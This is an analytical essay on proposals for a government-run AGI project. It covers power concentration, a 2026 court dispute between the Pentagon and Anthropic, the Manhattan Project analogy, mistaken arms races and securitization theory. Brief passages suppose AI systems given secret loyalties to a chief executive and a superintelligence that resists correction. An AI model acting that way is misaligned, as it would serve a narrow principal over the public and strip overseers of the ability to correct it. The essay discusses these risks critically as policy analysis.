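Leaving AGI to private companies also gives a few people a great deal of power. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of the leading AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic can't kill millions of people in half an hour, but each can decide, without having been elected, to release a model that other people might use to make biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to plant secret loyalties in AI systems, and that a chief executive could easily demand AI workers that answered only to him.

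However, the comparison with nuclear weapons also supports concerns about concentrated power. Polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and some members of Congress want to limit it. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. A national AGI project could give the president control of a second technology that might be just as dangerous.

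Aschenbrenner trusts constitutional checks more than CEOs. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he puts his hope in "the wisdom of the Framers", who divided power among the branches of the American government. But those checks have worked while presidents needed other people to carry out their orders, and Aschenbrenner himself argues that robotic armies may soon let rulers do without them.

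His case is stronger if competition between companies is unlikely to last. According to Forethought's coup report, frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, since training a model is very expensive but serving one more customer costs little. If the market is going to end up with one company, the choice may be between a private monopoly and a public one. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and some people on the left now favour nationalisation for democratic reasons like this. That is a good reason to prefer a public monopoly as long as elections work, but a leader who used AGI to seize power would no longer have to win elections.

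Bengio opposes racing but still wants a large role for the state. He argues that governments need to know much more about AGI development and have much more control over it, because private companies would otherwise put profits ahead of security. In 2024 he thought outright nationalisation was unlikely, and suggested partnerships in which companies do most of their advanced work under secure government supervision and sell safe products based on it. He also wanted new checks to prevent a "self-coup", in which a leader already in office takes unlimited power, and warned that these could take years to negotiate. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, the government would start its project before those checks were in place, and they might never be adopted.

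### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A legal dispute in 2026 tested how far the American government can go against an AI developer in the name of national security. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department demanded in late 2025 that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. It also offered to help the department switch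 to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He made the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, the official who had written the department's case against Anthropic emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

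In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising the government and had given the company no chance to respond first. The law Hegseth had used concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, and its lawyers had backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them.

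A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in a separate case under a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, it could produce one that would not do what the department wanted. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a supplier that was open about its restrictions, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

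In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree. For now, the government can exclude a developer from defence work for refusing its terms. Its attempt to stop all military contractors from doing other business with Anthropic failed in the California court. Hegseth used the label instead of the Defense Production Act, so neither ruling settles whether the government could force a company to provide AI for uses it had refused.

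According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the military's need for AI during "an active military conflict". Securitization theorists warn that governments can use a supposed emergency to claim exceptional powers, and a race with China could last much longer than most wars.

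Critics of a national project can point out that Anthropic was able to refuse, explain its reasons publicly and sue. The lawsuit also made the government's memo and emails public. In a state-run project, officials could approve the same uses without any independent company to object, and the public might never hear about it.

Proponents can reply that Hegseth had a point when he objected to "unelected tech executives" limiting what the armed forces of an elected government may lawfully do. Anthropic's refusal was also a weak check. The company's restrictions existed only in a contract, and it could neither enforce them nor see how the department used Claude. At the February meeting, Hegseth said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Having several companies protects the public from a dangerous use of AI only if enough of them refuse it.

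Henderson's warning also matters for Forethought's safeguards, which rely partly on companies writing rules against coups into their government contracts. Developers will be less willing to insist on such terms if the government can treat them as a security risk. Building the rules into the model would make them harder to ignore, but the majority's reasoning might apply to that approach too, because the majority was concerned that Anthropic could train Claude to refuse.

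## Is the wartime bomb project a sound comparison?

Proposals for a national AGI project are named after the Manhattan Project, which succeeded, and American officials now use the name for AI in general. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons notes in her criticism of such comparisons. His department has also posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. The comparison implies that money, talent and urgency would produce AGI as they produced the bomb. Critics of racing draw a different lesson, because the United States built the bomb to beat a rival that had already dropped out of the race.

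### What the Manhattan Project was

In August 1939, Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt urging the United States to work on an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. Roosevelt approved a programme in October 1941. Physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, and the project tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Three weeks later the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

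The Manhattan Project had cost $2.2 billion by the end of the war and employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*. The Veterans Breakfast Club puts the cost at roughly $30–50 billion in today's money and notes that the B-29 bomber cost even more.

Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* cites a historian who thinks that more than 600,000 people took part and that officials deliberately kept most of them from knowing what they were working on. Apart from one or two senators, Congress did not know either.

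The project had one customer, the American military, and one product. A single test in the desert was enough to show that it worked.

### How AI differs

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists the differences that critics usually raise. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI research, while the state took control of nuclear work early on. People also agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about those of the bomb after Hiroshima.

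AI companies sell access to their models, and some publish the weights for anyone to download. Gibbons quotes two experts who say nuclear weapons have no equivalent to such a public release. A government keeps a warhead safe mainly by preventing accidents and controlling who can set it off. An AI developer has to worry about what millions of strangers will do with a model and what the model might do by itself, and the wartime project offers little guidance on either problem.

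AGI also has no equivalent of the desert test that showed the bomb worked. People define AGI differently, so a government could declare victory too early or keep racing long after it had what it wanted.

The historian Adam Tooze sees the main difference as economic. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash, whereas halting the AI boom might. In the Financial Times column that this essay introduces, Tooze describes the wartime project as a model of state-run industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms. Technology companies first funded AI with their own cash, but the race to AGI now also depends on Wall Street. Its leading figures are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, so when they warn of existential risk,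 people suspect them of seeking regulation to protect their own position.

Tooze also thinks the comparison is too comforting, because it recalls brilliant scientists helping to defeat fascism. The first atomic bombs could destroy cities, but the danger to civilisation came only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. If he is right about the economics, rivalry with China is only part of why slowing down is hard, and an agreement with Beijing would not remove the pressure from investors.

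### When would a crash programme help?

Money can speed up a project only if there is useful work to spend it on. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, point out that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear weapons research in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. The basic science was missing, so nobody would have known what to spend the money on. By 1942, physicists had divided the problem into parts that different teams could work on at the same time, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives.

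Levin and Maas use "surface area" to describe how much of a problem people can work on in parallel. When it is small, progress depends on a few people having the right ideas in the right order, but when it is large, thousands of people can work at once and a government can speed up progress by spending more. They say a field has reached the "runway" once it has made the main theoretical breakthroughs and a huge injection of resources could finish the job within several years.

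In 2020 they thought AGI had probably not reached that point. Almost none of the leading researchers claimed to have a full plan for building it, and no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year. They proposed six signs to watch, most of which look very different in late 2026:

| Sign | What would favour a crash programme | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known sub-problems | A list of tasks that together would produce AGI | Partly present. Developers know many weaknesses of their models but do not agree on what AGI is |
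| Production function | Predictable returns on computing power, data and time | Mostly present, though the trends do not reveal when AGI will arrive |
| Capital intensity | Progress that depends more on equipment than on rare insights | Present. Developers compete for chips and data centres |
| Parallel approaches | Several possible ways around each obstacle | Mostly present. Some Chinese institutes are even exploring alternatives to scaling up language models |
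| Fast feedback | Quick tests of new ideas | Mostly present for software, less so for work in the physical world |
| Behaviour of insiders | Labs seek vastly more money, or governments become more nationalistic about AI | Present, although no government has announced a state-run sprint |

On this test, AGI is now much closer to being a "Manhattan Project away". Private investors have already supplied the money, though, so this does not mean a government should start such a project. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American GDP, which Levin and Maas converted to about $80 billion a year. They expected a sprint to have 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, more than companies could afford. Stargate's planned spending of $100 billion a year already exceeds the wartime peak. A government that wanted to spend ten times as much as Stargate would need $1 trillion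 a year, or about 3% of GDP.

A government could add the power to merge projects, impose secrecy and get priority access to electricity and chips. Aschenbrenner's case for a joint venture depends more on those powers than on public money.

The signs also look much worse for alignment than for capabilities. Nobody has a list of sub-problems whose solution would make a superintelligence safe, and developers struggle to show that even their current models are safe. If money buys faster progress on capabilities but not on alignment, a crash programme will widen the gap. Automated researchers might also find more alignment problems that can be worked on, but a government would need to know they had done so before relying on them.

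Governments can also misjudge how close they are to AGI. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on what people would now call AGI, though it had a very primitive idea of what building it would take. Levin and Maas worry that a government that believes it can sprint to AGI will assume its rival can too, and will start immediately even if it is unsure.

### How the project outlived its rival

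In June 1942, Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives three reasons. German experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. And the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that a chain reaction would not set the atmosphere on fire. Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme during the war, so the United States did most of its work on the bomb without a serious competitor.

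The Americans did not know this in 1942, but by late 1944 some people on the project did. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that his work lost its purpose once it was evident that the Germans had given up. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds at that stage.

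When he asked to go, the security officers produced a thick file of claims that he planned to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He easily refuted them, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons with colleagues. They agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. Many wanted to see whether the theory worked. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. The project had begun as a race against Germany. But Rotblat recalled its director, General Leslie Groves, remarking in March 1944, more than a year before Germany surrendered, that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies.

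At the Chicago laboratory, a committee under the physicist James Franck began to question the use of the bomb only after Germany's defeat. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) write in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. Either the news that Rotblat relied on had not reached them or they did not trust it. Secrecy inside the project may therefore have helped to preserve its original justification.

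Franck and colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations on a desert or a barren island. They predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, after attempts at international control had failed. They argued that even if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay it, because rivals would join more reluctantly if they were not sure the bomb worked. AI companies give their rivals proof that the technology works whenever they release a better model.

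The report did not change the outcome. The committee advising the government on the bomb had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Four physicists, Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi, then reviewed the question. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also said they had no special competence in political and military problems.

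In a last attempt in July, Szilard and 69 co-signers asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail (*A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard, 1945). Neither the president nor the secretary of war saw the petition before Hiroshima.

Belfield concludes that scientists should not give up their power too easily, because governments can't start or finish such a project without them. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws much the same lesson for AI. But the Manhattan Project scientists had the most power before the bomb existed, when nearly all of them favoured building it, and by 1945 they disagreed among themselves. AI researchers who object today can resign publicly and join a competitor, but they would lose much of that freedom in a secret national project.

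### The missile gap and other mistaken races

The "missile gap" is the critics' other main example. In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest, but it turned out to have only four. American analysts feared a surprise attack that would destroy most US bombers on the ground. The army and navy doubted the estimates, but officials sidelined both services.

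Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at RAND, realised that the Soviets could have built far more and had chosen not to. This undermined the assumption that they were seeking world conquest as Hitler had. But the new estimate was so secret that few people could learn from it, and the American build-up continued.

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl use both cases to argue that a country can bring a dangerous technology into the world sooner if it wrongly believes it is in a race. Without the American bomb project, for example, the Soviet Union would have had no secrets to steal and could not have built its own bomb so quickly. They expect such mistakes to be especially likely with AI, because software is hard to verify and progress is fairly easy to fake.

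In his longer essay, Belfield adds a case in which the Soviet Union made the mistake. The United States had ended its biological weapons programme, but the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and partly for that reason built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Readers of the essay objected that this is hindsight, and that the scientists were right to assume the worst when Hitler might win the race. Belfield largely agrees about the decision to start, but thinks it significant that neither build-up stopped when the truth came out. Another reader pointed out that he had chosen cases that fit his argument. Governments also underestimate rivals, as when the United States expected the Soviets to need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield replies that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale and was not claiming that either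 error is more common. There is also a long dispute about whether American decisions drove the Cold War arms race at all. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites research by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who found that they did not.

The history shows that a government should keep checking whether its rival is racing, and should decide in advance what would make it stop its own project, though it can't show that fears of a rival are usually wrong.

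Uncertainty about whether a rival is racing is also a weaker reason to race for AGI than it was for the bomb. If Germany had been racing, holding back could have been disastrous, and building the bomb carried little risk of accidentally destroying the United States. But an AGI project could go out of control in the country running it, whether or not anyone else was racing.

### What the comparison is good for

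Proponents can fairly say the Manhattan Project shows how fast a democratic state can act when it takes a technology seriously. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the project's real lessons are to gather talent and fund research steadily, and that China has learned them better than the United States. But a famous success is a poor guide to how often crash programmes work. The Congressional Research Service (2009) compared the Manhattan Project with the Apollo moon programme and with federal energy research in the 1970s, and observers have generally considered the energy research less successful.

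Hatz defends the comparison, arguing that it can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence, from which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang developed MAIM, makes ambitious proposals for international control easier to discuss, and shows what to avoid. One work in her review, by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would let key ideas leak, so rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work at the end. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants both a national project and a long lead.

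Safety advocates also use nuclear comparisons. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. *Today's AI Threat*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could reproduce the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dangers of the nuclear arms race. An official told that AI is as dangerous as the bomb may decide to regulate it, but may also decide that America has to build it first.

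## What does it mean to securitize an issue?

Securitization theory studies how people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. It began in Copenhagen near the end of the Cold War, when scholars were arguing about whether "security" should cover only military matters or also migration, the economy and the environment. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver asked what makes something a security problem. He rejected the common assumptions that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better.

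Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a full theory in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Their approach became known as the Copenhagen School. According to Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, it is popular in European universities but never gained much of a following in the United States, where much of the argument about racing to AGI takes place.

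### How words can give a government new powers

Wæver borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, is part of getting married. Wæver thinks that an official who calls something a security problem is similarly claiming a "special right" to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. If people accept the claim, the government can take steps that they would otherwise have resisted.

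The Covid-19 pandemic, which Baele and Thomson consider a textbook case, shows the parts of the process. In March 2020 President Macron declared France to be "at war" with the virus. Macron was the securitizing actor, the person who presents something as an existential threat. The virus was the threat, and the French nation and its citizens were the referent object, the thing in need of protection. The audience was the public whose acceptance he needed, and the exceptional measures included a lockdown. Sweden's leaders mostly avoided such language and appealed to individual responsibility.

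Security claims are powerful because they put one issue ahead of all others. If a state is about to lose its independence, its plans for schools and pensions no longer matter, because someone else may soon make those decisions. Wæver traces this reasoning to war, in which each side uses everything it has because the loser must submit. He argues that people can apply the same reasoning to nonmilitary threats.

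### A power plant and a missile

Futerman, who co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, uses a hypothetical case to show that the number of deaths does not decide what counts as a security issue. Country A builds a coal power plant near its border with country B, and the pollution kills about ten of B's citizens every year. Hardly anyone would expect B to bomb the plant. But if A fired a missile that killed five people in B, bombing the launch site would be a serious option.

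The distinction still has some basis. A missile is evidence of hostile intent, and A may fire another, whereas the plant's owners only want to sell electricity and might agree to fit filters. Wæver himself notes that security has traditionally been about one side trying to impose its will on another, which is one reason pollution fits the idea badly.

The same distinction may affect how officials see AI. A Chinese superintelligence resembles the missile, because a rival government would be behind it. An American company that lost control of its system would look more like the power plant, because it would have caused an accident while trying to make money. Officials whose job is to look for enemies may therefore find the Chinese danger easier to recognise, even if the accident is more likely. A superintelligence that resisted correction would also behave like an enemy, but officials would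 plan for one only if they believed it was possible.

### From a claim to its acceptance

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde classify issues as non-political, political or securitized. An issue is non-political if the government leaves it alone and nobody debates it in public. It is political if the government handles it through ordinary public decisions, with arguments, budgets and compromises. It is securitized if people accept it as an existential threat that justifies action outside normal procedures.

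AI development would be non-political if companies trained whatever models they liked and no official took an interest. It would be political if Congress debated the benefits and drawbacks of safety tests. It would be securitized if the government could merge the companies and classify their research on the grounds that the country's survival was at stake and there was no time for debate.

A speaker who presents an issue as an existential threat makes a securitizing move, which succeeds only if the audience accepts it. In the 1998 book, acceptance means that the claim has gained enough support that a government could justify emergency measures, even if it has not taken any. A country could therefore securitize AI without starting a crash programme.

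A speaker may also convince one audience and not another. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) describes how the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win public support for invading Iraq in 2003 but still got Parliament's approval. The paper uses the term "enabling audience" for the audience that can empower the speaker to act. For an AGI Manhattan Project, this would probably be Congress and the president, and a proposal could be popular among technology executives without persuading either.

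### Who has the authority to raise the alarm?

The Copenhagen School names three conditions that help a securitizing move succeed, which Stritzel (2007) discusses in a critique of the theory. First, the speaker follows the usual form of a security argument, with an existential threat, a point of no return and a way out. Second, the speaker has enough authority for the audience to listen. Third, the danger is relatively easy to present as a threat, as tanks at the border are.

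*Situational Awareness* follows this form closely. It presents a dictatorship with superintelligence as the threat, the intelligence explosion as the point of no return, and a government project as the way out.

In 1995 Wæver tied authority closely to the state. He wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". The 1998 book added lobbyists and pressure groups as possible securitizing actors, so a speaker without public office can have authority if the audience trusts them.

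Scientists often have this kind of trust. In *Second Only to Nuclear War*, Allan (2017) examines how climate change rose quickly up the international agenda between 1979 and 1988. Allan argues that scientists heightened uncertainty about the future in 1988 by comparing the danger to nuclear war, whereas the usual explanation is that they reduced uncertainty by reaching a consensus. Experts can also influence what happens after the alarm. In *Expert-Led Securitization*, Rubin and Baekkeskov (2020) apply the title's term to cases like the 2009 influenza pandemic in Denmark and Sweden, when experts dominated the administrative process that followed.

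A former lab insider has some of a scientist's authority and has also seen things that outsiders can't. Aschenbrenner writes that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understand what is coming. Most officials can't check this, so they have to decide whether to trust him. His work at OpenAI is a reason to trust him, and after leaving he no longer had to defend the company. But he had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he had a financial interest in the subject.

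People with the authority to raise an alarm do not necessarily control the response. Wæver warns that the state and its elites ultimately define the special right that a security claim creates. Szilard helped start the atomic bomb project but could not influence how the government used the bomb. AI researchers who tell a government that superintelligence threatens national survival may likewise have little say in how the government responds.

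### "The United States must win"

Aschenbrenner writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". The table compares this claim with an invented sentence that a researcher worried about loss of control might write. Some of the table's elements come from the surrounding argument.

| Element | "The United States must win" | "Humanity must not lose control" |
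|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | A former OpenAI researcher | An AI safety researcher |
| Referent object | The United States and its democratic allies | Humanity |
| Existential threat | China, or another rival that gets superintelligence first | Superintelligence itself |
| Exceptional measures | A government-led project at secure sites | An international ban or pause |
| Main audience | American officials and their advisers | The governments of all the leading AI powers |

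The word "national" establishes whom the policy should protect. "Win" implies an unnamed opponent and makes superintelligence the prize. "Must" rules out not competing. A reader who accepts the sentence has already agreed to race, though they can still discuss how to win.

This also helps explain why Aschenbrenner's claim that he is describing events, not recommending them, is hard to defend. "Superintelligence is a matter of national security" is phrased as a fact, but if officials accept it, they will give the work to security agencies and make it secret, which will help make the statement true.

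One sentence can't represent a book-length essay, however. Aschenbrenner is also trying to protect democracy in general, and he counts loss of control among the dangers, though he puts winning first in his plan.

Nothing in this analysis suggests that he is insincere. A securitizing actor may believe every word, and may be right.

### Can humanity be the thing to protect?

The invented sentence in the table would have been a difficult case for the early theory. In 1995 Wæver argued that the concept of security refers to the state. In his view, "global security" had no tradition of its own and made sense only as a criticism of national security.

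He and Buzan later revised this position in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009), where they acknowledge that the theory had concentrated on what they call the middle level of world politics, at which states and similar groups treat one another as friends or enemies. They introduced the term macrosecuritization for security claims above that level. A macrosecuritization can organise many smaller conflicts around one great danger, as the Cold War did. Its referent object may be a civilisation, an ideology or, most importantly for AI, humanity as a whole.

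Buzan and Wæver also explain why issues are most often securitized at the middle level. States readily see each other as threats, and it is hard to find an audience for claims about threats to the whole world. An American president can ask Congress for money to protect the United States, but no world legislature can approve emergency measures to protect humanity. Somebody who claims that humanity is threatened has to persuade several governments separately, and each government's national audience already worries about the others. The political scientist Nathan Sears has used the concept to study how great powers responded to dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change.

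### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Security language doesn't have to identify an enemy. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) uses the example of climate policy to argue that treating something as a risk follows a different logic from treating it as a threat. A threat is something to defend against, while a risk is a set of conditions that could lead to harm, which people usually respond to by changing those conditions or preparing for the harm.

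*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies a later version of this distinction to AI. The table follows the paper's comparison and adds an example of each approach.

| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct danger to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could cause harm | A problem that policy can adjust |
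| Aim | Defend against an outside threat | Improve governance and resilience | Get the best overall result through trade-offs |
| What it justifies | Secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions and margins for error | Compromise with other goals |
| AI example | Build ASI before China can | Test a model, and delay its release if the results are unclear | Decide who pays for a data centre's electricity |

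A risk-based framing suits the danger of losing control of an AI system. The causes may include poor testing, commercial pressure and gaps in scientific knowledge, and defeating a foreign rival would remove none of them. Precautions can also stay in place for decades, while people find it hard to sustain a state of emergency that long. But risk management assumes there will be time to notice and fix problems. If an intelligence explosion took only months, ordinary regulators might be too slow.

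Dramatic language does not always lead to dramatic measures, either. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (Methmann and Rothe, 2012) finds that people often describe climate change in apocalyptic terms, but that this has mostly supported risk management and rarely produced exceptional measures. A statement that AI could cause human extinction might similarly lead to testing requirements and new committees, which may be too little if the danger is large.

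### Why Wæver usually wanted less security

Desecuritization means moving an issue out of emergency mode and back into ordinary political bargaining. Wæver's slogan for it was "less security, more politics", and the 1998 book calls it the best long-run option.

Wæver thinks that in both security and insecurity, people believe they face a security problem, but only those who are secure have a response to it. He prefers a third condition, in which people no longer see the matter as a security problem, so he is not arguing for danger. Most Europeans, for example, never think about an invasion by Denmark, so they feel neither secure nor insecure about one.

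One of his reasons is that security claims give power to those who already have it. Communist governments in Eastern Europe could treat almost any contact with the West as a threat to the state and use that as a pretext to suppress it. West Germany's policy of détente, which accepted the existing order in Europe for the time being, was partly meant to remove that pretext. Wæver does not claim that détente brought down the regimes in 1989, but he thinks it softened them. By the final crisis, the ruling elites had lost confidence, and nobody was willing to call them back to order.

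He also worries that security language leads to the wrong remedies. In the early 1990s many people wanted to call pollution a security threat because the label attracts attention and money. Wæver discusses several warnings against this. Security agencies favour centralised solutions, which often work badly for environmental problems. People start to think in terms of "us" and "them", and because they expect threats from abroad, they may overlook the damage they are doing themselves. Buzan preferred to make producers and consumers bear the environmental costs of what they do, without giving the state emergency powers.

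The last of these warnings applies to the race because American officials who regard advanced AI mainly as a Chinese threat may pay less attention to what American companies are building. In a later paper, Wæver added that securitization tends to produce conflict and escalation between states, since measures that one country considers defensive can frighten another.

Despite his preference, Wæver accepts at the end of the 1995 essay that securitization may sometimes seem necessary, and he considers whether Europeans might use the fear of renewed power rivalry to hold their continent together. Health policy involves a similar trade-off. According to Baele and Thomson, treating HIV/AIDS as a security issue could raise awareness and bring in resources, but it also favoured national responses over international cooperation and gave military and intelligence organisations a larger role.

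### Where the theory is weak

Many scholars think the Copenhagen School pays too much attention to speeches. In *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, McDonald objects that it focuses on powerful speakers and the moment when they speak. Others emphasise routine work. Balzacq and colleagues explain that border guards, police and intelligence officers can turn migration into a security matter through shared databases and everyday procedures, without a leader declaring an emergency.

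AI could become a security matter in the same gradual way, through military contracts, export licences and security clearances. Investors would also press AI companies to move fast even if nobody had mentioned China. Critics of racing who rely on the theory may therefore expect too much from a change of language. But speeches and routines can reinforce each other, since a company that wants government support has reason to talk about national security.

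The political scientist Juha Vuori defends the focus on speech partly because it keeps speakers responsible for what they say. If securitization came only from routines and social forces, no particular person would be responsible for it.

It is also hard to tell when an issue has been securitized. The Copenhagen School never specified how much acceptance is enough. Some researchers look for a change in policy, but policies can change a little or a lot. It is also unclear what counts as an exceptional measure. Balzacq and colleagues cite research on the airport waiting zones where states hold some foreign travellers. These zones may look like a suspension of normal rights, but governments often create them through ordinary laws. Researchers could likewise disagree about whether the "DX" priority rating that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted for AI is an emergency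 measure or ordinary procurement.

Baele and Thomson add that scholars in this field seldom explain how they chose the speeches they study. A researcher who looks only at alarming speeches will find plenty of securitization. Critics also doubt whether a theory that contrasts emergencies with normal democratic politics works outside liberal democracies. Vuori has applied it to China, but with different definitions of the audience and of what counts as exceptional. This matters for AI because a race involves more than one country, and in China the audience that counts may be a small group of party leaders whose discussions outsiders cannot hear.

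A threat can be socially constructed and real at the same time, and this is the objection that matters most to the debate about racing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that successful securitization shows only that a portrayal was persuasive, not that the danger was existential. A danger can also be real before anyone has persuaded the public of it. The political scientist Rita Floyd calls this an "objective existential threat", and E-International Relations' *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security* applies the idea to large-scale climate change. Showing that Aschenbrenner constructs China as a threat, or that safety researchers construct superintelligence as a threat to humanity, is therefore no evidence that either is harmless.

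Floyd has proposed a moral test that takes this into account. Under it, securitization is justified if the threat is objectively existential, the referent object deserves protection, and the response is appropriate to the threat. Most critics of racing would agree that American democracy deserves protection. They dispute whether China is close to gaining a decisive advantage and, above all, whether a race is an appropriate response if it makes war or loss of control more likely. Both questions depend on evidence about China's plans, the technology and the likely effects of racing, which securitization theory doesn't provide.

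## Has AI been securitized, by whom, and before what audience?

Many influential Americans have described AI as a matter of national survival. In securitization theory, such claims are only attempts to securitize AI, which succeed if the audience that can grant emergency powers accepts them. Researchers have mostly studied the speeches because they are easier to collect than evidence of acceptance.

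### How American institutions talk about AI

In the most detailed study, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific experts, and two news outlets, CNN and the New York Times. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary". They took most of the codes from securitization theory and added the rest after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and checked which codes appeared together.

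They found both threat-based and risk-based framings in the government texts. The threat-based texts linked security with adversaries and military uses, while the risk-based texts linked risk with regulation and monitoring. Across the collection, "regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once, while "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times.

The contrast is clearest between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety.

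| Share of all codings in the document | Commission report (2019) | Biden's order (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

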